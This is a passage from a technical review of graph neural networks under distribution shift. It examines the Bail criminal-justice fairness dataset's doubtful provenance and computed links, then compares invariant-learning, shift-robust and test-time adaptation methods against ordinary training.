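Much of the research on GNNs in criminal justice uses one dataset, the Bail graph. It probably describes people who left North Carolina prisons between 1977 and 1980, although papers describe it as 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. A plain neural network that ignores the graph's links has outperformed a standard GNN on this dataset. None of the studies discussed here reports a court or police force using a GNN.

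### What the label is supposed to mean

Agarwal and colleagues built the graph in 2021. Each node is a person with 18 features covering criminal record, demographics and other details. They use race to check whether predictions are fair. In the main text, they say the label separates people who should get bail, because they are unlikely to commit a violent crime, from people who should not. But in the appendix, they say the model predicts who is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime" after release.

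Later papers also disagree about what the label represents. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) calls it the bail decision. In *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) and *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023), it is whether the defendant is on bail. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the risk of violent crime in the text but as "Bail decision" in a table.

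These descriptions can't all be right. According to the papers, everyone in the data was released on bail, so a label for being on bail would be the same for everyone. The other two descriptions would lead to very different models. A model trained on bail decisions learns to imitate judges, including any prejudice they have, whereas a model trained on reoffending learns to predict what defendants do. If judges became more lenient, the bail-decision label would change for the same criminal record, but the reoffending label might not.

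### Where the data probably came from

Two papers from 2020 used similar data before anyone had turned it into a graph. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* used data on 18,876 defendants from "an anonymous county". *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* describes bail outcomes from two state courts between 1990 and 2009, but cites a work published in 1988, which is too early to include them.

The cited work is by Peter Schmidt and Ann Witte, who studied people leaving prison. Their codebook, *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988), covers everyone released from the state's prisons from July 1977 to June 1978 and from July 1979 to June 1980. Without defective records, the two groups have 9,327 and 9,549 people, for a total of 18,876. The files have 19 variables, enough for 18 features and a label.

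Both numbers are very unlikely to match by accident. The evidence is still indirect, because Agarwal and colleagues cite a different source, a 2015 article on race and sentencing. Comparing the two data files would show whether the match is accidental.

If the match is right, the graph contains no bail defendants. The natural label in the North Carolina data is whether a person had returned to prison in the state by April 1984, when Schmidt and Witte had the records searched. This label isn't limited to violent crime, and it misses offences that led to no prison term or to prison in another state. The codebook counts Hispanic, Native American and Asian prisoners as white, so the race variable only separates Black people from everyone else. The data would also be more than 45 years old.

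The records also lack at least one variable for 8,519 people, or 45% of the total. According to the codebook, the flags for alcohol problems and hard drug use are set to zero for all of these people, and those zeros are meaningless. A GNN trained on the full file would treat the zeros as evidence that the person had neither problem.

A more serious possibility is that the features reveal the label. One of the 19 variables is the number of months until the person returned to prison, which is usually zero for people who didn't return. If the label is return to prison and all the other variables are features, the features include this number, and a positive value almost always means that the person went back.

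It is unclear from the published scores whether this happened. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* tested a neural network without a graph on about 8,000 of the bail records. The network was 64% accurate, and its precision and recall imply that always choosing the more common label would have been about 63% accurate. A similar network was 88% accurate on the full set of 18,876 records. This gap could arise if only the full set contained the revealing variable. But a model that fully exploited that variable should score above 88%, and the two tests differed in other ways, including how the threshold for a positive prediction was chosen.

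### Links that repeat the features

Nobody observed the links in the Bail graph. Agarwal and colleagues calculated them by measuring the distance between two people's features and converting it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 / (1 + distance)

They linked two people if their similarity was at least 60% of the maximum. This gave 321,308 links, an average of 34 per person.

Because the features determine the links, the graph contains no information that the features lack. If X is the table of everyone's features and A is the adjacency matrix, then P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X). Links could still help a model in practice, since averaging over similar people reduces noise. But they don't show who committed a crime together or who shares an address, which are the kinds of facts that might justify using a graph.

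Calculated links also change whenever the features do. Suppose the maximum similarity is taken separately for each person, and one person's closest match is at a distance of 1. Their highest similarity is then 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.3, which allows links to anyone within a distance of about 2.3. If someone with an identical record joins the data, the highest similarity rises to 1 and the cutoff to 0.6, which reduces the distance limit to about 0.7. The first person could lose all their old links even though their own record hasn't changed.

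Recording practices have the same effect. In the North Carolina files, zero years of schooling means the information is missing, so two people may look alike only because clerks didn't record their education. If a prison system started recording it properly, both the feature and the links based on it would change. Both changes would affect a GNN, while a model without the graph would be affected only by the change in the feature.

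Predictions on the Bail graph are already sensitive to small errors. When Agarwal and colleagues added random noise to the features, a GCN changed its prediction for 22% of the test defendants, and GraphSAGE, another common GNN, did so for 41%. Their training method, NIFTY, reduced these figures to 13% and 26%, but it also lowered the GCN's AUC from 0.87 to 0.81, while GraphSAGE's rose slightly. They added noise only to the features, whereas real recording errors would also change the graph when the links were recalculated.

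### A plain network does better

In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the links help by comparing an MLP, which ignores them, with a GCN and two GNN methods designed for fairness, FairGNN and NIFTY. They tuned all four and used the same rule to choose the final version of each.

They used two measures of fairness between racial groups. The parity gap is the difference in how often the model predicts the positive label for each group. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, but only among people whose true label is positive. Both are in percentage points.

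| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (no graph) | 88.1% | 0.91 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| GCN | 84.5% | 0.89 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| FairGNN | 84.5% | 0.89 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| NIFTY | 77.7% | 0.81 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The MLP was the most accurate and had by far the smallest parity gap, while the equal opportunity gaps were practically the same. Qian and colleagues conclude that the dataset is unsuitable for testing fair graph methods, which seems right. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* had already reported that an MLP does well on these data and gave the same explanation, that the links come from the features. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* still used the dataset in 2025.

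By Qian and colleagues' counts, 41% of one racial group and 34% of the other have the positive label, so a model that predicted every label correctly would have a parity gap of about 7.5 points, almost the same as the GCN's. A smaller gap is fairer only if the groups should receive positive predictions equally often, regardless of their labels. There may be good reasons to think they should, especially if the labels reflect biased policing, but one can't establish this from the gap alone.

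About 78% of the graph's links join people with the same label. In the simple model of the second section, such high homophily would make neighbours quite informative. Here the graph doesn't help, because the MLP can already learn from the features whatever makes linked people alike.

Qian and colleagues propose a replacement graph, "New Bail." They removed 40,000 links between people of different races who share the negative label, and added 39,000 random links between people of the same race and label. On this graph, the GCN's accuracy rises to 92.2%, while the MLP's stays at 88.1%. The GCN's parity gap also grows, to 10 points.

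New Bail can test whether a method uses links without absorbing the racial pattern in them, but it provides little evidence about how the method would work in court. The new links depend on the true labels, so they give the GCN information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. A court could not draw such links for a new defendant without already knowing the outcome.

The team also collected two Twitter graphs, neither about crime, with links that people made themselves by following one another. In one, the task is to tell basketball players from baseball players. The GCN was 95% accurate and the MLP 67%, so a GNN can gain a lot from real links.

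A criminal justice graph with real links might connect people whom the police arrested together. These links would add information, but they would also add a new source of distribution shift. More patrols in one area would produce more arrests, and so more links, there. Using these links would also raise a defendant's predicted risk because of other people's records.

### Accuracy and racial gaps after a shift

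A model can be fair on its training data and unfair elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, using the Bail graph and other datasets. They split the Bail graph into communities, groups of nodes with many more links inside them than chance would produce. They kept five large communities, trained on the first (B0) and tested on the other four (B1 to B4).

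Links in this graph connect people with similar records, so each community is a group of similar people. The test resembles training on one type of defendant and using the model on others. It doesn't show how the model would do in a new court or state, and if the data do come from North Carolina, all five communities cover the same prison system over a few years.

Their main fairness measure is equalised odds. It compares how often the model is right about each racial group, first among people with a positive label and then among people with a negative one, and averages the two differences:

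gap = ½ (|TPR₁ − TPR₀| + |TNR₁ − TNR₀|)

TPR and TNR are the shares of positive and negative cases that the model classifies correctly, and the subscripts mark the two groups. If the model correctly classifies 80% of positive cases in one group and 70% in the other, and 90% and 84% of negative cases, the gap is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points. Both papers abbreviate their measure as "EO", but Qian and colleagues count only the positive cases, so the gaps in the two papers aren't comparable.

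The table includes FatraGNN, the method that Li and colleagues propose. Every figure is an average over five runs.

| Test community | Accuracy: MLP | Accuracy: GCN | Accuracy: FatraGNN | Gap: MLP | Gap: GCN | Gap: FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 70.5% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 7.5 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| B2 | 64.3% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 6.5 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| B3 | 60.8% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 6.3 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
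| B4 | 63.1% | 69.4% | 72.6% | 3.3 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Average | 64.7% | 70.2% | 72.3% | 5.9 | 10.4 | 1.9 |

These accuracies are far below those on the unsplit graph, where the MLP scored 88% and the GCN 84%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different training sets. Always choosing the more common label would be right for 62% of people in the whole graph, so the MLP may have learned almost nothing that carried over to the new communities.

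The GCN did better than the MLP here, the reverse of the earlier result. Averaging over similar people may have made it less sensitive to details specific to B0, though a difference in tuning could also explain the result. The GCN's racial gap was larger than the MLP's in all four communities. EERM, a method designed to keep GNNs accurate under shift, raised average accuracy to 71.3% but still had an average racial gap of 7.7 points.

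### Why the racial gap can grow

Li and colleagues trace the gap to two properties of a graph: how much the racial groups' features differ and how racially unbalanced people's neighbourhoods are. The reasoning is similar to the earlier calculation for homophily. If the two groups' average features differ by D, and a share p of the people in each node's average (including the node itself) belong to its own racial group, then one round of averaging changes the difference between the groups to (2p − 1)D.

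Averaging removes the difference when p is one half and leaves 80% of it when p is 0.9. When p is 0.1, the difference is as large as at 0.9 but has the opposite sign, so a network can still tell the groups apart. A model might therefore look fair on a training graph with mixed neighbourhoods but treat the groups differently on a segregated one.

The team proves that the gap has an upper limit, which rises with both properties. This limit shows when unfairness is possible but not how large it will be, and the team says it didn't aim for a tight one. Some direct support comes from an experiment in which most models became less fair after the team rewired two of the test communities to make neighbourhoods more lopsided.

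FatraGNN is designed to prepare a GNN for such changes during training. It trains a second network to predict each person's race from the GNN's representation, and trains the GNN to make those predictions less accurate. Another component creates altered copies of the training graph with more lopsided neighbourhoods and larger differences between the groups. The GNN is then trained to give people with the same race and label similar representations in the original and the copies.

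FatraGNN had the highest accuracy and the smallest equalised odds gap in all four communities. Some of its gaps are very uncertain, though. In B4, for example, the gap was 2.5 points with a spread of 6.7.

The figures for NIFTY, one of the methods it beat, probably also contain errors. NIFTY's parity gaps in the four communities are 7.21, 3.21, 6.21 and 3.21, all with a spread of 4.54. Its equalised odds gaps are 9.57, 3.57, 5.57 and 2.57, all with a spread of 2.8. Separate tests on four graphs are very unlikely to produce the same decimals and the same spread each time. The main comparison with the GCN doesn't depend on these figures.

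### When the labels themselves change

Li and colleagues assume that the relation between the graph and the label stays the same everywhere, so their tests are meant to cover covariate shift but not concept shift. That assumption is doubtful in criminal justice, because labels come from arrests, reports and prison records, which depend on what the authorities do as well as on what people do.

In the North Carolina data, Schmidt and Witte could follow the first group for 70 to 81 months after release but the second for only 46 to 57, because both searches took place in April 1984. If 0.6% of the people still out of prison returned each month, 36% would have returned after 75 months but only 26% after 51. A model trained on the first group would therefore overestimate the second group's recorded returns even if both groups behaved identically.

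The same two groups would allow a more realistic test of shift than communities do. Researchers could train a model on people released in 1977–78 and test it on those released in 1979–80, counting returns over the same number of months for both. A difference in accuracy would reflect changes in the people, the prisons or the police over two years.

Crime forecasting has a harder version of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues list crime forecasting among the applications of GNNs, citing a 2020 paper. In a typical design, each node is a district and links join neighbouring districts. The network predicts how many crimes will occur in each district, but the available label is the number that the police record.

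Two districts may have 100 burglaries each, while residents report 60% of them in the first district and 30% in the second, perhaps because residents there trust the police less. A model trained on recorded burglaries will then predict half as many in the second district. If trust improves there and reporting rises to 45%, recorded burglaries will increase by half with no change in crime. This is a concept shift, because the label (the number of recorded burglaries) has changed while the conditions used to predict it have not.

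Policing can then widen the false difference. Suppose patrols discover 10% of the unreported burglaries in each district, which brings the records to 64 and 37. Because of these figures, the police move their patrols to the first district, where they now discover 30% of unreported burglaries. They discover none in the second, so the records become 72 and 30. The first district's recorded burglaries have risen from 1.7 to 2.4 times the second's, although the true numbers are still equal. A model retrained on the new records would recommend even more patrols in the first district.

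Message passing can spread these errors to other districts, just as it can spread the faulty brain measurement described in the second section. If residents of neighbouring districts start reporting more crime, a district's forecast may rise even though its own crime and records haven't changed.

An ordinary test won't reveal any of this, because the test labels come from the same records. A model could match the labels perfectly and still be badly wrong about where crime happens. Researchers would need a separate measure, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime.

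### Use by courts and police

The research papers mostly treat criminal justice as a possible use of GNNs. Qian and colleagues write that concerns about bias are limiting the use of GNNs in sensitive tasks such as predicting criminal behaviour, and Li and colleagues make a similar point about criminal justice as a whole. None of these papers describes a trial with a court, prison or police force. Some agencies may still use GNNs, since agencies and their suppliers may not publish how their software works.

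The published results would give a court little reason to adopt a graph-based risk tool, even without the legal limits covered in a later section. The main dataset has an uncertain label and links that add no information, and the tests of distribution shift on it use only data from within it. A useful trial would need a documented outcome, observed links, and a test in a jurisdiction not used in training. It should also compare the graph model with one that doesn't use the graph, because that comparison changed the conclusion on the Bail data.

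## Can training or adaptation make a graph model withstand shift?

Researchers have developed many methods to make GNNs more accurate under shift, some that change the training and others that adjust the network or its input after deployment. Several have produced large gains in particular tests, but none has reliably beaten ERM across datasets and kinds of shift, and some have done much worse than it. One reason is that the training data often don't contain enough information for any method to tell lasting patterns from accidental ones.

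### Penalising uneven errors

Invariant learning rests on the idea that a lasting pattern should work about equally well everywhere. If a model's error is low at one hospital and high at another, the model probably relies on something that differs between them. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, turned this idea into a training method for GNNs called Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM). It minimises

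variance(L₁, …, L_K) + β × mean(L₁, …, L_K)

where L₁ to L_K are the model's average losses, or risks, in K environments, and β sets the importance of the mean. The table applies this to three made-up models.

| Model | Loss in three environments | Mean | Variance | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0267 | 0.327 | 0.057 |
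| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

Models A and B have the same mean loss, so ERM would rank them equally, while EERM ranks A higher because its loss varies less. The EERM objective can also favor a worse model. With β at 0.1, it ranks model C above B, although C does no better than B in any environment and much worse in two.

Many node-level datasets consist of a single graph from one environment, so EERM has to generate other environments. It uses several generators that add and delete edges in the training graph but keep the original labels. The generators are trained to maximize the variance of the loss across environments, while the GNN is trained to minimize both that variance and the average loss. Because the generators change only edges, they can't directly imitate a shift in node features, such as a scanner that raises every feature value. And if an edge affects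 a node's label, deleting the edge but keeping the label trains the network on a wrong label.

Wu and colleagues use a small example to show why ERM alone is not enough. One feature causes the label. A second feature results from the label, plus noise whose strength depends on the environment. ERM gives the second feature a weight of 1 / (2 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the environmental noise. The weight is one third if s is 1 and close to one half if s is near zero, so ERM gives more weight to the misleading feature when it is less noisy during training.

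They also state that minimising the variance alone gives the right weights, 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. This seems too strong, because if only the second feature changes between environments, a model that ignores both features also has the same loss in every environment. The mean term rules out such a useless model.

### Matching the labelled nodes to the rest of the graph

Another approach uses unlabelled data from the target distribution during training. Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021), in *Shift-Robust GNNs*, consider a common situation in which people have labelled nodes from only one part of a graph. Their method, SR-GNN, minimises

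(1/M) Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × d(Z_train, Z_random)

where M is the number of labelled nodes and wᵢ is the weight of node i. Z_train and Z_random are the network's representations of the labelled nodes and of a random sample from the whole graph, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are.

The weights make the labelled nodes resemble the whole graph. Suppose 80 of 100 labelled patients in a population graph come from one large hospital, whose patients make up only half of the graph. Weights of 0.625 for those 80 patients and 2.5 for the other 20 would give each group a total weight of 50. If the average loss is 0.1 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, the weighted loss is 0.35 instead of 0.20, and improving predictions for the second group lowers it more than it would without the weights. SR-GNN calculates the weights from each node's position in the graph. It keeps every weight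 at 0.2 or more and leaves each class's total weight unchanged.

The distance d compares the means of the two sets of representations, then their variances and higher moments, up to the fifth. If representations range from −1 to 1 and the means are 0.4 and 0.1, the first term is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The network can reduce this penalty by learning similar representations for both groups.

Matching can do harm if the balance of classes differs between the training and target groups. For example, a perfect representation might give every patient +1 and every healthy person −1. If half of the training group are patients but only a fifth of the target group are, the means are 0 and −0.6. Penalizing this difference pushes the network towards representations that mix up patients and healthy people. Matching also can't correct a concept shift, because it assumes that a given representation goes with the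 same label in both groups.

SR-GNN recovers some of the accuracy that graph models lose to biased labelling, but probably less than its paper's main result implies. The paper reports that the method recovers at least 40% of the loss. That figure compares SR-GNN, built on a newer network called APPNP, with an ordinary GCN. Applying the same idea to the GCN gives a fairer comparison. On Cora, a citation network, biased labelling cut the GCN's accuracy from 80.8% to 67.6%, and the shift-robust version reached 69.6%, recovering about 15% of the loss. On PubMed, biased labelling cut accuracy from 79.8% to 60.6%, and the shift-robust version reached 67.0%, recovering about a third.

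### Replacing the part that shouldn't matter

Augmentation creates new training graphs by altering old ones. For example, three of the motif graphs described earlier are a cycle on a tree, a house on a ladder and a grid on a wheel, and only the motif determines the label. Combining every motif with every base, while keeping the motif's label, gives nine graphs. Each base now appears once with each label, so the base no longer helps predict the label.

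DIR (*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*) and a similar method, GREA, create environments in this way. In a real graph, however, the network has to infer which part is the motif. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, worked out what happens if it confuses the motif with the base. Suppose the motif disagrees with the label in 25% of training graphs and the base in only 15%. The network wrongly identifies the base as the motif, so it keeps the base with its label and swaps in motifs from other graphs. In the new graphs, the base still disagrees with the label 15% of the time, but the motif now disagrees 50% of the time, no better than chance.

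Their experiments fit this analysis. When the motif was the stronger clue in training (a strength of 0.8 against 0.6 for the base), GREA was 82.9% accurate after the shift and ERM 77.3%. When the base was stronger (0.9 against 0.7), GREA fell to 39.0% and ERM to 42.7%. GREA therefore helped when the misleading base was the weaker clue, but hurt slightly when the base was stronger and help was most needed.

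Random changes to the training graph can also lower accuracy. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training. DropEdge raised a GCN's accuracy on later papers in the ogbn-arxiv network from 38.6% to 41.3%, but lowered it from 91.6% to 81.0% on an artificially shifted version of Cora. A GNN had generated the labels in that version of Cora, so they probably depended on the edges that DropEdge removed. FatraGNN, the fairness method tested on the Bail graph, also trains on altered copies and depends on choosing alterations that resemble the real shift.

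### Adapting after deployment

A hospital could instead adapt the model once it has data from its own patients, before it knows any diagnoses. A simple way to do this is to correct brain scans using the new site's averages. GTrans, a method from Jin and colleagues, goes further by editing the test graph while leaving the trained network unchanged.

With the true labels, one could edit the graph to reduce the network's actual loss. GTrans has no labels, so it reduces a substitute loss:

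Σ [1 − cos(zᵢ, ẑᵢ)] − Σ [1 − cos(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the network's representation of node i, ẑᵢ is its representation after some edges are removed at random, and z̃ᵢ is its representation when the graph's features are shuffled. The loss uses cosine similarity, and it is low when a node's representation stays similar after edges are removed but differs from the shuffled version. GTrans takes five or ten small steps that change features and delete edges to lower this loss. It limits the number of edge changes but not the changes to features.

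Jin and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the true loss if the two losses' gradients are positively correlated. A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. For a small step, the true loss changes by about −(step size) × (dot product of the gradients). With a step of 0.1, a dot product of 0.8 lowers the true loss by about 0.08, and a dot product of −0.5 raises it by about 0.05. The hospital can't check the sign of the dot product, because computing the true gradient requires the missing diagnoses.

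In their tests, GTrans scored higher than ERM in 20 of 24 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gain was 5.0 points and the largest loss was 0.6. It helped far more with corrupted data. When 30% of the nodes in Cora had random features, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 44% to 67%. That experiment was easier in that the test graph had the same structure as the training graph and GTrans could also use the training labels. None of the datasets was medical, and editing a patient's graph carries the added risk of removing a real abnormality. *From Noisy to Native* (2025) instead uses a large language model to restore the test graph.

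Other methods update the network. Tent adjusts the layers that rescale the network's internal values, so as to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled data and make them more certain. If a network gives one of two classes a probability of 70%, the entropy is 0.61, and raising that to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, whether the class is right or wrong. In the earlier example with homophily of 0.3, where the network was usually wrong, Tent's objective would reward greater confidence in wrong predictions. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Tent did better than ERM in 12 of 18 combinations and slightly worse in the other six.

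*T3R* (Truong and Lazovik, 2026) updates almost the entire network. It trains the network on a second task that needs no labels, and rotates the gradients from that task to approximate those of the main task. This gave a relative improvement of at least 9.37% over no adaptation on classification benchmarks with a change of domain. Updating more of the network allows larger corrections, but it can also do more damage if the rotated gradients point in the wrong direction, and the updated network differs from the one the developers tested.

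### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Other teams have rerun EERM more than any other method, and its record is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that it beat ERM on most of their datasets, with an average gain of about 10% at detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions in the Elliptic network. When Jin and colleagues tested it, EERM beat ERM in only 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network that fitted in memory. On Cora with a GCN, EERM was 87.2% accurate and ERM 91.6%. One difference is that the original EERM code left out the GCN's scaling for well-connected nodes, which Jin and colleagues restored. Leaving it out may have weakened the network and given EERM more room to help.

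Hao, Chen and colleagues tested EERM again in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (October 2026). On Elliptic with GraphSAGE, EERM's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.9%, against 75.1% for ERM. With a deeper network called GCNII, it was 58.6% against 65.9%. But Jin and colleagues had reported only 56.1% for ERM with GraphSAGE on the same dataset. The two teams may have calculated or averaged the score differently, but the 19-point gap between their results for the same baseline is larger than nearly any gain from a specialised method.

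Most other methods have a similar record. Chen and colleagues compared 12 of them with ERM on eight datasets of molecules, coloured digits and sentences. Eight of the 12 had a lower average score than ERM. The best was GALA, which Chen's team developed, with an average of 73.6% against ERM's 65.8%. Much of that lead came from the coloured digits, where GALA scored 69% and ERM 22%. On the other seven datasets, GALA averaged 74.3% and ERM 72.1%.

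The choice of network can matter more than the training method. Gui and colleagues' 2022 benchmark showed that training methods followed different trends under covariate and concept shift, but its graph-level tests used only one type of network. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) ran seven training methods on three networks of similar size. One used message passing with an extra node linked to all the others, one used attention between all nodes, and one, GPS, combined message passing and attention. They used four covariate shifts from the benchmark: new digit colours, longer sentences, and motif graphs with new bases or new sizes.

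Besides ERM and Mixup, the methods were:

- IRM, which looks for a representation that suits the same classifier in every environment
- VREx, which uses EERM's objective with real environments instead of generated ones
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the environments with the highest loss
- CORAL, which matches the correlations between features across environments
- DANN, which trains the network to hide the environment from a second network that tries to identify it

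The table shows accuracy after the shift, averaged over the four tasks.

| Training method | Message passing | Attention | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.7% | 70.6% | 86.1% |
| IRM | 45.4% | 70.7% | 86.1% |
| VREx | 40.8% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 46.3% | 74.4% | 83.5% |
| CORAL | 52.3% | 72.8% | 83.9% |
| DANN | 50.0% | 69.9% | 81.9% |
| Mixup | 46.2% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

Replacing the message-passing network with GPS raised ERM's average by 40 points, whereas the best change of training method raised the message-passing network's average by less than seven. With GPS, no specialised method beat ERM by as much as 0.1 points. VREx did especially badly on motif graphs with new bases, where it lowered GPS's accuracy from 92% under ERM to 68%. It also lowered accuracy on familiar graphs, from 94% to 80%, so the variance penalty seems to have interfered with learning in general.

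These numbers depend on the setup, though. In Niv and Rabin's tests, the message-passing network with ERM scored 47% on new bases and 37% on new sizes, while Gui and colleagues had reported 69% and 52% for the same shifts. Niv and Rabin chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on familiar data, as a real developer would have to, which may explain some of the difference. Attention-based driving models also lost accuracy on unfamiliar road layouts, so attention is not a general remedy.

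The results also depend on the kind of shift. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GeSS*, tested 11 learning methods on ten shifts in particle physics, materials science and drug discovery. Their networks process points in space, such as atoms or detector readings. No method was best under every shift. The following results are for one network, EGNN:

- On molecules with new core structures, the best method without any target data had an AUC of 0.683, and ERM had 0.682.
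- DANN, which here also used unlabelled target data, raised accuracy on a new type of particle decay from 70.7% to 77.4%, but didn't help with noisier collisions.
- Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled target examples cut the average error in predicting a material's electronic properties from 1.10 to 0.63.
- Fine-tuning on only 100 labelled examples of noisier collisions reduced accuracy from 87.7% to 84.2%.

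Zou and colleagues also used labelled target data to choose every method's settings, which a new hospital usually couldn't do.

Large pretrained graph models haven't removed the problem either. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, published in May 2026, compares 12 ordinary and pretrained methods under four kinds of shift, and a different method leads in nearly every test. When tested on later scientific papers, every method lost at least 9.6 points. The method with the smallest drop doesn't always perform best after the shift. On one molecular dataset, GraphSAGE's AUC fell the least, by about 0.10 to 0.57, while a pretrained model called OFA lost 0.17 but still ended at 0.67. The benchmark includes no training methods designed for shift, such as EERM or IRM, so it can't show whether they beat ERM.

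The most consistent recent gains come from Hao and colleagues' own method, Co-Train. It trains one network on the labels and another on a task that needs only the graph, such as telling real nodes from corrupted ones, then learns how much of the second network's output to add to the first's. On Elliptic with GCNII, the better version of Co-Train averaged 79.8%, 14 points above ERM. It also beat ERM on later arXiv papers and on social networks from new regions. However, the paper's claim that Co-Train beat every baseline on arXiv with a GAT doesn't match its own results for papers from 2018 to 2020, where EERM scored 45.5% and the better version of Co-Train 45.0%. Some of EERM's other arXiv scores are identical to those in the original EERM paper, including the spread between runs, so the team probably copied them instead of rerunning the method. Co-Train looks promising, but so did EERM in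 its first paper. Co-Train still needs tests by other teams and on data from medicine, driving or criminal justice.

### What mixed data can't reveal

Better engineering can't solve all of this, because the training data may not contain the answer. Chen and colleagues prove this with graphs made of two parts. The same argument works for two patterns in brain scans from two equally large hospitals:

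| Pattern | Agrees with diagnosis at hospital 1 | Agrees at hospital 2 | Agrees in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accidental | 90% | 70% | 80% |

If the hospital labels are available, the lasting pattern is easy to spot. Without them, only the pooled data is left, and in it both patterns agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time. Swapping the patterns' roles would produce exactly the same data, so any algorithm that picks the right pattern before the swap will pick the wrong one after it. More patients or a larger network wouldn't help.

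Some methods try to infer the missing environment labels from the data. Chen and colleagues tested two of them, MoleOOD and GIL, on graphs where the misleading part predicted the label more strongly. MoleOOD was 34.8% accurate and GIL 40.1%, both worse than standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM), at 42.7%.

Chen and colleagues then identify two extra assumptions that would make the task possible. The first is that every accidental pattern varies in strength between at least two training environments, while the lasting pattern stays the same. This fails if both hospitals use the same scanner for their sickest patients, because the scanner's effect then looks as stable as the disease's. The second is that one pattern is more closely tied to the label than the other throughout, which excludes the example in the table.

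GALA relies on these assumptions. It first trains an ordinary model and splits the training graphs by whether the model classified them correctly. If the model relied on an accidental part of the graphs, that part should differ between the two groups. GALA then looks for what graphs with the same label share across the groups. When the accidental part was the stronger clue to the label, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM.

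However, the two assumptions are not always enough to identify the lasting pattern. Suppose one pattern agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of the pooled scans and another in 90%. The first may be lasting, while the second agrees 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at the other. Or the second may be lasting, while the first agrees 85% of the time at one hospital and 75% at the other. Both explanations satisfy both assumptions and produce the same pooled data. GALA's proof of success also assumes that the ordinary model's mistakes separate the accidental parts cleanly, which nobody can confirm from pooled data alone.

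### Using hospitals and cities as environments

In practice, a medical team usually knows which hospital each scan came from, and a driving company knows the city. The proof does not apply to data with these labels. But the labels help only if the sites differ in relevant ways. Ten hospitals that use the same scanner software, for example, count as one environment with respect to that software.

Each site also needs enough cases to reveal a difference between sites. In the two-hospital example, the accidental pattern's agreement with the diagnosis differs by 20 percentage points. With 11 people per hospital, the size of the smallest ABIDE site, that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 100 people per hospital, it is about 3.7 standard errors. Even then, some accidental connections will look stable across hospitals by chance, because a brain graph has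 thousands of possible connections.

The differences between training sites must also resemble the difference at the new site. In *GeSS*, Zou and colleagues tested GroupDRO on new particle decays after grouping the training data by type of decay, and it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 72.6%. For noisier collisions, they grouped the data by the number of detector readings, which only roughly reflects the noise, and GroupDRO lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 83.0%. Similarly, training on several cities may prepare a driving model for another city's road layouts but not for snow if the training data has none.

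Finally, invariant learning needs a pattern that holds across sites. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, or police forces record crime differently, the relation between the graph and the label may change from site to site. Invariant learning would then discard useful information or rely on a pattern that is stable but only weakly predictive. The brain-scan results are a reason for caution, since the general methods for shift did worse on average than an ordinary GCN even though the sites were known.

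Developers can sometimes make up for missing environments by building in what they already know. With the Frenet coordinates, developers of driving models could do without a dataset of unusual bends, but they had to know in advance that road shape would change and that drivers would still follow the road.

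## Can a deployed graph model show when it should not be trusted?

No training method makes a GNN reliable on every new graph, so its users need to know when it is likely to be wrong. The model's own confidence is an unreliable sign of this. In the worked example from the second section, after homophily falls, the network is right about 57% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can do well on artificial shifts, but on scientific papers from later years, a well-known detector caught only 13% of the shifted cases while raising false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones. No method that uses only the inputs can detect a pure concept shift.

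### How a shift changes the meaning of 90%

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap t between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When a network chooses between two classes, a gap of 2.2 between their logits gives a softmax confidence of 90%. The network is calibrated at that level if 90% of the predictions it makes with that confidence are right. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences.

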